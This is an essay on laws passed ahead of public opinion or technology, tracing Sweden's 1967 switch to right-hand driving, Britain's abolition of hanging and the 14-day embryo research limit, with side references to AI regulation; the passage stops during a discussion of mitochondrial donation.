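# When Lawmakers Acted Ahead of Public Opinion and the Rules Held

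## What it means for a law to run ahead

Usually, a product or practice spreads, people notice the harm it does, a majority comes to want something done, and then the legislature acts. A law runs ahead when lawmakers skip part of that sequence. The British Parliament stopped the hanging of murderers in 1965, when polls showed that most people wanted to keep the death penalty. Two years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, before any state had done so.

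Some laws of this sort have lasted for generations. Legislatures repealed others within a few years, and a few stayed in force long after the worry behind them had gone. Governments considering rules on artificial intelligence, including rules on systems that nobody has built yet, now have a practical reason to ask why the outcomes differ so much. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, describes their position as a choice between regulating too little, which exposes citizens to risk, and too much, which may push innovation abroad.

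### Ahead of the majority, ahead of the technology

The word "ahead" covers two situations. A *counter-majoritarian* rule is one that lawmakers pass while polls or a referendum show that most voters oppose it. An *anticipatory* rule is one that they make before the thing it governs exists or is widely used.

A law can run ahead of public opinion without being anticipatory, and the reverse is also true. Sweden's parliament voted in 1963 to move traffic to the right-hand side of the road, eight years after more than four in five voters had rejected the idea in a referendum, but driving on the right was not new. Britain's 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, which Parliament enacted in 1990, was anticipatory because no laboratory could then keep an embryo alive that long. Many laws are neither, such as the American Do Not Call list of 2003, which gave people relief from telemarketers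 they had complained about for years.

Few clear examples exist of a law that both went against majority opinion and came before people had experience of the technology it covered. This is probably because pollsters rarely ask about things that do not exist, and voters seldom hold a firm view against a technology they have never used. The nearest case may be the American seat-belt interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Regulators in effect imposed it on new cars from 1973, before drivers had any experience of it, and drivers hated it. The evidence that a majority opposed it is angry letters to Congress and disconnected wires, which is weaker than a referendum.

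A law can also run ahead of technology when the harm is already widespread but no remedy exists. When Congress ordered carmakers in 1970 to cut exhaust pollution by about 90 percent, no car on sale could comply. Such a rule is called *technology-forcing* because it sets a standard that no existing product can meet and a deadline for meeting it. An established industry can fight this kind of rule from the day the bill appears, while few people have reason to oppose a ban on something nobody owns.

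Legislators fairly often act against majority opinion. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025) compared 4,192 votes that legislators cast on 33 American state laws with how their own districts voted after citizens petitioned to put those laws on a statewide ballot. The two matched 66% of the time, and voters struck down 15 of the 33 laws. Agreement on ordinary laws is probably higher, because each of these laws had opponents motivated enough to gather signatures against it. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips 2012) used surveys and found that state policy on 39 questions matched majority opinion only half the time. But a policy that doesn't match may be either behind the majority or ahead of it, and the match rate does not separate the two.

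Survey results and votes on the same law can also differ. As Matsusaka points out, survey questions usually cover the idea of a law without its details, and early polls on ballot measures are poor predictors of the final vote. A claim that lawmakers defied the public is therefore strongest where the public voted, as it did in Sweden.

### When a rule has held

An early rule has *held* if it is still in force, people obey it, and it stayed in place after someone had both the means and a motive to break it.

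A law can stay in force without being widely obeyed, and it can be obeyed without being tested. The American national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which Congress introduced in 1974, remained law for years while huge numbers of drivers on open highways ignored it. Swedes obey the rule about driving on the right, but since the changeover in 1967 no driver has had any reason to keep left, because doing so risks a head-on collision. If that law was tested at all, it was in the four years before the changeover, when parliament could still have backed down. The 14-day limit on embryo research was easy for scientists to obey until 2016, when laboratories first grew human embryos to nearly that age. It has come under pressure since then, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, has concluded that there is a strong case for extending it to a maximum of 30 days, under strict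 conditions.

A rule is *untested* if it is still in force but nobody has yet had the means or a motive to break it. Such a rule may well turn out to be strong, but a lack of violations doesn't show that it is, because a weak rule that nobody has tried to break would have the same record.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that a high rate of compliance with existing treaties is little evidence that a demanding treaty would survive. The paper responds to scholars who had found that states generally comply with international agreements despite very little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. It compares this reasoning to that of a school board member who attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She hears equally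 few wrong notes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier pieces. States choose treaties in much the same way, and most treaties ask for only modest departures from what the signatories would have done anyway.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the argument with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them by the same amount. As the agreed cut gets bigger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so a deeper treaty needs the threat of longer retaliation to keep both sides complying. With the numbers they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut. The deepest cut that any threat can protect, even one of endless retaliation, is about 37%. These figures depend on the assumptions, and courts and police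 enforce a national law, while a tariff treaty relies only on retaliation by the other side. Still, the general pattern seems likely to apply to legislation, so years of perfect compliance with a rule that requires no change in behavior are a poor guide to what will happen once people can gain by breaking it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of why lawmakers might want to act early, and why they are likely to get it wrong, comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Collingridge argued that avoiding a technology's bad effects requires knowing that it has or will have them and being able to change it to avoid them, and that these two conditions are seldom met at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are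 plain, "control has become costly and slow".

The book's main example is the motor car (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Seventy years later the damage was obvious, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things.

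Early rules are appealing because few people lose anything when a technology is restricted before it has owners, employees and customers. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that checks the dilemma against forty years of experience, traces the later difficulty of control to the groups that come to have an interest in the technology's continued use.

Early rules go wrong for the same reason, because the lawmakers who find it easiest to act know the least. Gervais (2010), in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, calls technologies "inchoate" when they are far from fully developed and can evolve unpredictably, and argues that the risk of regulatory failure is proportional to how inchoate the technology is. Early laws often miss their target because public debate tends to group loosely related techniques under a single name, such as cloning or nanotechnology, and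 a law written around that name can restrict harmless work while missing the dangerous kind. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this sort of problem let researchers easily get around clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that premature statutes can lock in early designs and protect the large firms that can afford to comply. One of Dickinson's examples is Mississippi's 2024 law requiring social media platforms to check users' ages, after which the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Dickinson would rather rely on the general law of fraud, injury and contract, which judges extend case by case. Dickinson's argument is a good one against detailed codes for young industries. It is much weaker where the harm is irreversible, since courts compensate people after they have been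 injured. It is also weaker against simple prohibitions. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of work on the global governance of AI, reports that bans have historically been more effective, though whoever writes one still has to specify the harm it is meant to prevent.

The dilemma is less strict than its name suggests. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" or "late", and foresight is a matter of degree. Croy observes that the electric car was arguably new in 1990, yet its effects were far easier to forecast then than those of the petrol car were in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks* takes this further by separating the novelty of a technology from the novelty of the harm. If a new machine burns fuel or leaves a known chemical behind as waste, regulators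 know what to look for. The most contentious environmental fights of the past half-century mostly began when scientists discovered a new way for something familiar to do damage, as with the refrigerant gases that turned out to destroy ozone. If that is right, it matters more to a legislature considering early action whether it understands how the harm would come about than whether the device exists yet.

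The power to control also varies, and is sometimes strong at the start. Governments pay for much scientific research and can attach conditions to the money, as the United States did when it suspended funding for experiments that could make dangerous viruses spread more easily.

Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as fatal either. He had little faith in better forecasting, so he advised making decisions that are cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related strategies such as keeping several technical options open. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that in a technology's early days nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) still treats forecasting as a second way out, alongside agile regulation. Researchers would try to predict which futures a technology might bring and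 which rules the people living in them would accept.

The advice to stay flexible has a drawback for legislation, because a rule that supporters can easily revise is usually one that opponents can easily repeal. Lawmakers who act ahead of the evidence therefore have to decide whether they worry more about being stuck with a mistake or losing a rule that works.

### The cases

In the table, "tested" has the strict meaning given above: someone had the means and a motive to break or undo the rule.

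| Rule | Year | Ahead of | Tested? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British "red flag" law on road locomotives | 1865 | Technology (the motor car) | Yes, once light cars arrived | Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896 |
| Driving on the right, Sweden | 1963 | Majority | Only before the 1967 changeover | In force |
| End of hanging for murder, Britain | 1965 | Majority | Yes; MPs voted repeatedly on restoring it | Held |
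| Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | 1967 | Technology | Barely; the means exist, the motive has been weak | In force |
| US Clean Air Act limits on car exhaust | 1970 | Technology | Yes, at once | Carmakers complied years late, after extensions |
| US seat-belt interlock | 1973 | Technology, and probably the majority | Yes, at once | Congress barred the requirement in 1974 |
| Abolition of the death penalty, France | 1981 | Majority | Yes; some deputies tried to restore it | Held; in the constitution since 2007 |
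| Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases | 1987 | Technology (substitutes) | Yes | Held; scientists detected illegal production in the 2010s |
| 14-day limit on embryo research, Britain | 1990 | Technology | Since 2016 | In force; the Nuffield Council on Bioethics sees a strong case for up to 30 days |
| California's zero-emission car quotas | 1990 | Technology | Yes | Regulators dropped the first quotas in 1996 but kept the programme |
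| Protocol banning blinding laser weapons | 1995 | Technology | Barely; few armies have wanted them | In force |
| Stockholm congestion charge | 2006 | Majority | Yes | Held; permanent since 2007 |
| Australian carbon price | 2011 | Majority | Yes | Parliament repealed it in 2014 |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Technology, in part | Too early to say | In force, with duties starting in stages |

Rules that applied to an existing industry were tested almost immediately, and several were weakened. The weapons bans have held up best, but they have also been the least tempting to break.

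People tend to remember the early rules that are still in force, because they still live under them, and forget the ones that lawmakers soon repealed. Anyone who judges early lawmaking only by the rules that lasted will therefore think it safer than it was.

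## How lawmakers pass a rule that most voters oppose

When Swedish politicians moved traffic to the right side of the road despite a referendum against the change, they used several of the methods by which legislatures pass rules that most voters oppose.

### Sweden changes sides

Swedish law had required travellers to keep left since 1734. By the middle of the twentieth century, everyone else on the European mainland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, so drivers sat next to the kerb and had a poor view of oncoming traffic when they overtook.

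Officials had wanted the change for decades. According to the government's eventual bill (Kungl. Maj:t, 1963), a panel of experts already thought in 1929 that it would be necessary sooner or later. County and city councils chose the members of parliament's first chamber for eight-year terms, while voters elected the second chamber directly. In 1930 the first chamber backed an inquiry into the change, but the second rejected it. In 1945 the first chamber voted for the change itself, and the second again refused.

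A committee that the government appointed in 1954 recommended that Sweden switch to driving on the right, against its chairman's wishes. Its main reason was traffic across the borders, which had grown from about 865,000 vehicle crossings in 1952 to nearly 1.1 million in 1953. The safety case was weak, since the committee could link only 49 of the 32,706 road accidents that police investigated in 1953 to Sweden driving on the opposite side from its neighbours. It expected the switch to cause more accidents for the present generation and fewer for later ones. It admitted that any such calculation rested on loose assumptions, but gave more weight to the long term.

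The minister responsible proposed an advisory referendum before parliament decided. The parliamentary committee Tredje lagutskottet later reprinted his reasoning in its *Utlåtande i anledning av dels Kungl. Maj:ts proposition angående övergång till högertrafik* (1963). He thought the public should have a say because opinions differed and the change would upset everyone's habits on the road. Critics called the question too complicated and the public too easily swayed, but he replied that an information campaign would let citizens reach an objective view. On 16 October 1955, 82.9% voted to keep driving on the left and 15.5% voted to switch to the right. Turnout was about 53%, so the opponents made up some 44% of the electorate.

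Traffic kept growing after the vote, and so did the estimated cost of switching. *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, by Baldwin, an American highway engineer who watched the changeover, gives estimates of 16 million kronor for a switch in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. In December 1960 the government appointed a senior roads official to recalculate the cost, and in April 1961 the assembly of the Council of Europe urged governments to consider a common side of the road. The bill followed in February 1963. The government expected to spend about 400 million kronor, planned the switch for 1967, and proposed to pay for it with a special tax on vehicles over four years.

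Members of parliament answered with more than a dozen motions, several of them hostile. Börjesson (1963) called it unreasonable to act directly against the people's advice and asked for a second referendum. Hagberg (1963) observed that the government's reasons were largely those supporters of the change had given in 1955. In May 1963 parliament approved the switch by almost six to one.

A six-person commission ran the preparations for more than four years, with two groups of ten advisers and a staff of specialists. Researchers found in simulations that drivers who practised on the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes than drivers who had never practised, so the commission advised against early training and concentrated on the weeks around the changeover. Workers put up duplicate signs in advance and covered the ones that would have confused people. They painted the new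 road markings in white beside the old yellow ones, and drivers had to follow the yellow ones until the day of the changeover. Nearly all buses had their doors on what would become the wrong side, so operators bought about 4,000 new buses and rebuilt some 3,500. The preparations cost over 600 million kronor, 50 percent more than the government had told parliament. The vehicle tax covered almost all of it, and car owners had to buy only new headlamps directly.

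Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at five in the morning on Sunday, 3 September 1967. Officials stopped traffic for about five hours in most of the country and for up to 28 hours in Stockholm. They temporarily lowered speed limits, and nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at pedestrian crossings.

Baldwin reports that in the first two months after the switch, accidents happened at about the usual rate and fatal accidents well below it, although injuries to cyclists and moped riders rose in the first weeks. Popular Science reports 1,077 road deaths in 1967, down from 1,313 in 1965. That drop overstates the effect of the switch, since Swedes drove on the left for eight months of 1967 and lower speed limits would have saved lives on either side of the road. Total deaths later gradually rose again, while deaths per 100,000 cars kept falling. It is hard to tell from these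 figures how much safer driving on the right was, but the surge in deaths that many people feared did not happen.

No party campaigned to return to driving on the left. Reversing the change would have meant paying for the signs, markings and buses a second time, and bringing back the confusion at the borders that had started the argument. Nobody's income depended on driving on the left, and the special tax had ended. In a poll nearly two months after the switch, 57% of Swedes were in favour of it and 20% against. This may have been only "acceptance of the inevitable", as Baldwin wondered, but either way a party would have won few votes by promising to reverse the switch. Sweden was therefore a fairly easy case. A ban or a yearly charge burdens its opponents for as long as it lasts, so they have a reason to keep fighting it.

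### How unusual Sweden was

Legislatures rarely overrule a referendum, but they often depart from majority opinion as measured by polls. Lax and Phillips found that American state policy in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education, matched majority opinion only half the time. National surveys interview too few people in most states to show what each state thinks, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the views of different kinds of people in each state, then weighted the estimates by how many such people lived there. States where more people wanted a policy were much more likely to have it, and policy matched opinion more closely on issues that had attracted more public attention. Policy can still often differ from majority opinion, because support may have to climb well past 50% before a legislature acts.

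A match of one half is also what states would get by picking their policies at random. Matsusaka, in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, compared policy with opinion on ten prominent issues across the 50 states and found that they matched 59% of the time.

Policy looks more democratic when researchers ask whether it moves in the same direction as opinion. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, collected 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which American opinion on a policy shifted significantly, and checked what the government did next. When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. The agreement was strongest for large, lasting shifts on prominent issues, and they concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion. They also warned that this did not prove American government was democratically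 responsive throughout. A government can move towards the public for years and still have a law that most people dislike, if the law started far enough from what they wanted.

When Congress goes against majority opinion, it is mostly by failing to pass popular bills. Between 2006 and 2022, Congress decided on 103 major bills that pollsters had also asked large national samples about, and its decisions matched the majority's view 55% of the time. Four in five of the bills it passed had majority support, and only about one in ten of the 103 was an unpopular bill that passed.

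Of the 103 bills, ten were unpopular overall and sharply divided Democratic and Republican voters, and Congress passed one of them. Another ten were about equally unpopular with both parties' voters, and Congress passed five, including a free trade agreement and the 2008 bank rescue. The numbers are small, and wars and financial crises account for several of the cases, but the pattern suggests that a legislature can pass an unpopular bill more easily when the opposition is spread across both parties than when it is concentrated in one.

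### How legislators get it through

Voters can probably punish an unpopular law only if some party offers to undo it. Sweden's Social Democrats governed alone in 1963 with about half the seats, so the majority of almost six to one for driving on the right must have included much of the opposition. François Mitterrand declared his opposition to the death penalty before he won the French presidency in 1981, although polls showed most people in favour of it. The National Assembly then abolished it by 363 votes to 117, and Jacques Chirac, the leader of a rival party, voted with the government.

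When parties are divided internally, their leaders can allow a free vote, in which members follow their consciences without party discipline. The British government allowed one on abolishing hanging. Sydney Silverman, a Labour backbencher, introduced the bill, and the Commons gave it a second reading in December 1964 by 355 votes to 170. The government did not have to stake its survival on the result, and voters who wanted hanging back had to find out how individual MPs had voted.

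Lawmakers can also ask experts first, which gives them a reason for their decision and can change the question. The Swedish government asked the 1954 committee whether the country should switch to driving on the right, but it asked the official it appointed in 1960 only what the switch would cost. By then the committee's report had also won support for an early change from the roads board, the traffic safety council, fifteen county administrations, the main motoring clubs and the federation of industries. Britain similarly referred embryo research to a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock before legislating on it. Expert advice is not enough by itself, though, as Swedish experts had recommended the change without success in 1935, 1940 and 1954.

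Timing also matters. The Swedish vote came sixteen months before the 1964 general election, when opponents could complain about a plan and a modest tax. By the 1968 election, the new arrangement had been in place for a year. Australia's government had worse timing. Its carbon price took effect in July 2012, fourteen months before an election that the opposition fought largely on a promise to abolish it.

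A long gap between passing a law and enforcing it gives people time to get used to it and officials time to prevent failures that would discredit it. This was the most important measure in Sweden, since a botched changeover to driving on the right could have killed people on the first morning. But the gap is safe only if opponents cannot use it effectively to fight the law. When Congress ordered cleaner cars in 1970, it gave manufacturers about five years, and they used part of that time to press for extensions. Swedish motorists had no comparable organisation opposing the switch, and their main clubs supported it.

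### The democratic objection

The objection to passing rules that most voters oppose is usually called the counter-majoritarian difficulty, a term the American legal scholar Alexander Bickel used in 1962 about judges. He argued that when the Supreme Court strikes down a law, it overrides the elected representatives of "the actual people of the here and now". According to The American Prospect, he even called judicial review a "deviant institution" in American democracy.

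Bickel assumed that the legislature represents the majority. Seifter (2021) disputes this for the American states in *Countermajoritarian Legislatures*. Electoral districts there often let the party with fewer votes win a chamber, and Seifter finds that this has happened hundreds of times in the modern era. Governors, who are elected statewide, often have a better claim to represent the majority. *The New Countermajoritarian Difficulty* extends the criticism to the U.S. Senate, where each state has two seats regardless of population.

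This is a different problem from Sweden's. Seifter uses a deliberately minimal test, that the party with the most votes should win, and Sweden's parliament would have met it comfortably. Eisler notes that scholars now apply Bickel's term to courts, legislatures and even voters whose influence they see as harmful to democracy, which makes it not much use for deciding whether a particular law was legitimate. The two complaints are better kept separate, because fairer districts would fix the one Seifter describes but not the problem of a fairly elected parliament that ignores the public on a single question.

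On that narrower question, the Swedish dissenters had a good case. Svanström (1963) pointed out that Sweden rarely held referendums and that the result of this one had been overwhelming, yet the government introduced its bill without holding another. The referendum was only advisory, so parliament broke no rule. But parliament had asked for the public's advice, and the minister had told critics that voters could form a sound view, so it is awkward to argue afterward that the matter was too technical for them.

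The oldest defence of lawmakers who do this is that representatives are there to use their judgement. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gave up his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. The argument is strongest when legislators know something the public doesn't, or when the facts have changed since the public last spoke. In Sweden the facts had changed, at least in part. Hagberg was right that the arguments were the same as in 1955, but traffic was much heavier by 1963, and each year of delay had made the switch to driving on the right more expensive.

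Some defenders go further and say that legislators may act on the opinion they expect voters to hold later. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls this anticipatory representation. It fits the Swedish poll of 1967. As a general licence it is weak, because opinion on most issues moves slowly. Few of the questions that pollsters repeated over several Congresses between 2006 and 2022 showed any strong shift, so a lawmaker who counts on the public coming round will usually be wrong, at least within a few years. (Congestion charges are among the better-known exceptions.)

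The second reply is that voters can vote the lawmakers out. Burke gave up his Bristol seat in 1780 when he saw that he would lose it. But an election covers dozens of issues at once, and few people choose a government over which side of the road to drive on. The methods that make unpopular laws possible also weaken this reply. If the large parties agree, voters have no large party to vote for instead. If the law takes effect only after the next election, voters must judge it before they have seen it work. The more legislators protect themselves in these ways, the less they can use elections to justify the law. That justification is stronger in Mitterrand's case than in Sweden's, because the French knew his position when they voted for him.

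The third reply is that a law can always be repealed, but how easily depends on the country's institutions. Voters in some American states can strike down a new state law directly. Repealing a law through Congress is much harder. Of 69 bills that had majority public support and needed to pass both chambers, the House passed 60 and the Senate only 37, and a repeal bill has to pass the Senate too. In 2014, 55% of Americans favoured repealing the 2010 health insurance law, but Congress did not repeal it. The next Congress voted for repeal, and President Obama vetoed the bill. By the time a president who would have signed a repeal took office, most people wanted to keep the law.

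Swedes had a realistic chance to repeal the switch to driving on the right until it took effect on the morning of 3 September 1967. The second chamber they elected in 1964 could have cancelled it at the cost of some wasted roadworks. After the switch, repeal was still legal but would have been prohibitively expensive. The British Parliament gave opponents of its own unpopular law a firmer guarantee of a chance to end it. The 1965 Act that abolished hanging for murder was due to expire in July 1970 unless both Houses voted to keep it. They did so in December 1969, when most of the public still supported hanging.

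## Drawing a limit before science can reach it: the 14-day rule on embryos

Embryo research was a less familiar subject than hanging when the British government took it up in 1982. Kenneth Clarke, then a junior health minister, later told MPs that there had been little public controversy about it at the time, or even knowledge of it, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of debates in Parliament. Four years earlier, Louise Brown had been born in Oldham, the first baby to come from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The technique gave scientists living human embryos to study, and no British law covered what they did with them, so they could lawfully have tried to clone a person.

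In July 1982 ministers appointed an inquiry under Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher. Its terms of reference, which Hansard (1984) reprints, covered "recent and potential developments", so ministers wanted advice on IVF and on techniques that nobody had yet mastered. In July 1984 the committee recommended letting scientists study human embryos under licence for 14 days after fertilisation, and making it a crime to use one in research after that.

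Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Under the Act, no licence can permit anyone to keep an embryo after a structure called the primitive streak has appeared. The law presumes that the streak has appeared by the end of 14 days, counted from the day the egg and sperm came together and excluding any time the embryo spends frozen. Scientists must therefore stop at 14 days even if an embryo is developing slowly.

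### Why fourteen

The primitive streak is a line of cells that forms about two weeks after fertilisation and marks where the spinal cord will develop. Before it forms, an embryo can split into twins, and most of its cells will become the placenta and other tissue that the body discards at birth. People who accept research on early embryos often say that no individual exists until the streak appears, because before then nobody can tell whether the embryo will become one person, two or none. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Background briefing 14 day rule Ethical considerations* also traces the limit to sentience, since an embryo at this stage has no nervous system and so cannot feel.

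Neither argument requires the limit to be 14 days. An embryo cannot feel anything on day 15 either, so a concern with sentience would support a later limit. Someone who thinks embryos deserve protection may reply to the twinning argument that an embryo that could become two people deserves no less protection than one that can become only one. Clarke supported research, but he told the Commons that he saw development as continuous and could not name a single moment when a human life begins.

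The committee had trouble agreeing. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, used newly opened government files to reconstruct its meeting of 9 November 1983, which was spent entirely on embryo experiments. Anne McLaren, a biologist and the committee's most senior scientist, explained the stages of development, and the members gradually settled on the primitive streak as the dividing line. Franklin stresses that the biology was sound but did not determine the law, since other facts about embryos could have supported other laws. Seven of the sixteen members still dissented on embryo research, particularly on creating embryos for research.

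Warnock preferred a number of days to a stage of development because law needs certainty, as she explained in an account published by the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility and genetics charity. If the limit had been a stage, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have replied that it was growing unusually slowly, and each case would have needed an expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote, and everyone can keep records and examine them.

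A rule like this is a *bright-line* rule, meaning that people can see a breach without exercising judgement. Warnock's argument explains why the limit should be a number, but it would equally support 10 or 30 days. The primitive streak explains why the number is near 14. Warnock accepted that the choice was partly arbitrary, though not in the sense that the committee "drew it out of a hat", a remark quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

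Clarke told MPs in 1990 that the researchers were content with 14 days. Until 2016, embryos survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*.

### A majority for a ban

The committee's compromise almost failed within a year. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister then sitting as an Ulster Unionist, introduced a private member's bill to ban embryo research altogether. Under his bill, nobody could create or possess an IVF embryo except to help a named woman bear a child. Two doctors would apply on her behalf, and the minister would have to approve the application.

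Hansard's *Human Embryos* (1985) shows how strongly some people felt. On the morning of the debate, 15 February 1985, MPs presented the last batch of a petition to protect embryos that had gathered two million signatures in less than two months. Powell told the House that he had felt "revulsion and repugnance" on reading the Warnock report, and that he would make the same plea to an assembly of atheists. He also objected to letting a panel of experts decide case by case whether a process he found inherently repugnant should go ahead.

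MPs gave the bill a second reading by 238 votes to 66. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) concluded that the vote had probably ended any chance of a law based on Warnock's compromise.

But private members' bills get little time, and the Commons did not finish the bill's report stage. On 7 June Andrew Bowden, a Conservative who had won first place in a ballot to propose a motion, asked the House to sit for as long as it took to complete the remaining stages. Opponents first debated the formal order to hold a by-election in Brecon and Radnor, and Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985) records some 25,000 words and two votes on it. Bowden could not begin until 2.15 p.m., fifteen minutes before the debate had to stop. Michael Foot, the former Labour leader, replied that a subject like this needed a government bill, and that Bowden's method would ruin the system for everyone else's bills.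 Foot was mid-sentence when time ran out (Hansard, 1985).

The government could have rescued the bill by giving it extra time. The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) blamed disunity among ministers, since most of the Cabinet had abstained, although the Leader of the House and the Chief Whip had voted with Powell. When Ken Hargreaves tried to revive the bill in 1986, he complained that a minority's tactics were thwarting the will of Parliament. His complaint was fair, given the voting figures. Britain has a 14-day rule instead of a total ban partly because a small group of MPs used up the bill's debating time on a Friday.

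### The votes of April 1990

The government consulted the public in 1986, published its plans in 1987 and brought in a bill in late 1989. The bill contained two versions of one clause, one allowing research under licence and one forbidding it. The Lords chose to allow research, and the government then put the choice to the Commons. Ministers took no collective position and allowed a free vote. Clarke, by then health secretary, warned that if MPs threw out the whole bill, the law would stay as it was and researchers would be free to set their own limits. Opponents of research therefore could not get a ban by blocking the bill.

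On 23 April 1990, after more than six hours of debate, MPs rejected the ban on embryo research by 364 votes to 193, then approved the clause allowing research by 362 to 189. The division lists in Hansard show that Margaret Thatcher, Neil Kinnock and Paddy Ashdown, who led the three largest parties, all voted against the ban.

The change from the 1985 vote came mostly from a rise of almost 300 in the number of MPs voting against a ban. The number voting for one fell by only 45. About 300 MPs had voted on Powell's bill, on a Friday, when many go home to their constituencies, while more than 550 voted in 1990. The 1987 election had also brought in new members. Powell's large majority probably partly reflected who had stayed in London, and it may never have represented the whole House.

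Scientists had also used the time well. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body with ethical guidelines, and by 1990 ministers knew of no embryo research in the country that the body had not approved. According to the Labour MP Harriet Harman, the Royal Society asked its 2,000 fellows for their views and only three expressed doubts. Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital had just learned to test embryos for their sex, so couples at risk of passing on a disease that affects only boys could choose to have a girl. This gave MPs an example of what the research was for.

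Polls gave less guidance. One MP cited a Gallup survey in which 58% supported embryo research to help with genetic disorders. The Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, which opposed the research, had commissioned the survey. Alistair Burt, a Conservative who favoured a ban, replied that the pollsters had also asked about research aimed mainly at identifying and discarding affected embryos, and that a majority opposed it. People who give opposite answers when the question changes probably have no settled view. Franklin likewise finds it unclear whether most of the public supported IVF or embryo research when the committee began its work. The evidence therefore does not show that the 14-day rule went against majority opinion.

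Warnock thought the number itself had decided the outcome, calling the cut-off "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament" in an interview excerpted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site. The votes cannot confirm this, because MPs chose between licensed research and none, never between 14 days and another limit. But the speeches suggest that the cut-off helped. Opponents kept warning of a slippery slope, and John Hannam, a Conservative who supported research, answered that the best way to avoid one was "to erect the fence before the dangerous part".

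### What the rule is made of

Under the 1990 Act, nobody may create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), an independent regulator that the Act set up. The authority may license a research project only if it judges the work necessary or desirable for one of the purposes that Parliament listed, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. That judgement takes expertise, and reasonable people may disagree about it. The authority cannot allow exceptions to the 14-day limit, however, and a scientist who keeps an embryo longer faces up to ten years in prison.

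Some MPs disliked giving so much power to an unelected body. Ian Paisley told Clarke that people wanted the minister himself to be responsible. Clarke replied that this would put ministers in a permanently awkward position by making them take political sides on medical and scientific questions. The minister would appoint the authority's members and lay its code of practice before Parliament.

Allowing research within the limit was as important as punishing research beyond it. Franklin calls the British approach "strict-but-permissive" and describes it as a bargain in which scientists could continue their research in return for accepting close supervision backed by the criminal law. This gave them a stake in the rule, because a laboratory that broke it would have endangered everyone's work. When scientists began to call for a longer limit, Warnock warned that opponents would use the attempt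 to put all embryo research in jeopardy, according to a newspaper article preserved by News Sniffer. Under Powell's bill, British embryo researchers would have had no work to protect and therefore much less reason to defend the law.

Franklin contrasts Britain with Germany, whose law on embryos rests on an absolute principle. The German law has stayed rigid while public support for the principle has declined. The British law has changed several times and kept enough public confidence to survive the changes.

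Parliament also made some parts of the law easier to change than others. Ministers can add to the list of research purposes through regulations, which need only a vote in each House. The 14-day limit is in the Act itself, so changing it takes another Act. In 1990 William Cash, a Conservative MP, worried that ministers might use regulations to extend research past the limit, and Clarke assured him that ministers would not take such open-ended powers. A rule that is easy to revise is also easy to repeal, and this arrangement partly solves that problem by letting lawmakers allow research for new purposes without reopening the argument about the limit.

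### Letting new science in

Parliament first used this flexibility for stem cells, which researchers learned to extract from human embryos in 1998. Scientists hoped to use them against degenerative diseases, a purpose that was not on the 1990 list. In December 2000 MPs voted 366 to 174 to add it, New Humanist reported. David Alton, who had opposed embryo research as an MP in 1990 and now sat in the Lords, asked his fellow peers to wait for a committee to study cloning and stem cells. They refused by 212 votes to 92, according to the UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2000* (2001), and the limit stayed at 14 days.

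Cloning caused more trouble because the Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and a cloned embryo comes from an unfertilised egg. In 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the Act did not cover such embryos. Parliament hurriedly passed a separate ban on placing one in a woman's womb. Higher courts later overturned the ruling and brought cloned embryos back under the Act.

Mitochondrial donation was a harder case, because it changes what children inherit. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, carry a few genes of their own that pass from mother to child. Faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal illness. To avoid this, doctors can move the main genetic material from the mother's egg, or from an embryo, into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child has a small amount of the donor's DNA, and a daughter would pass it on to her children.

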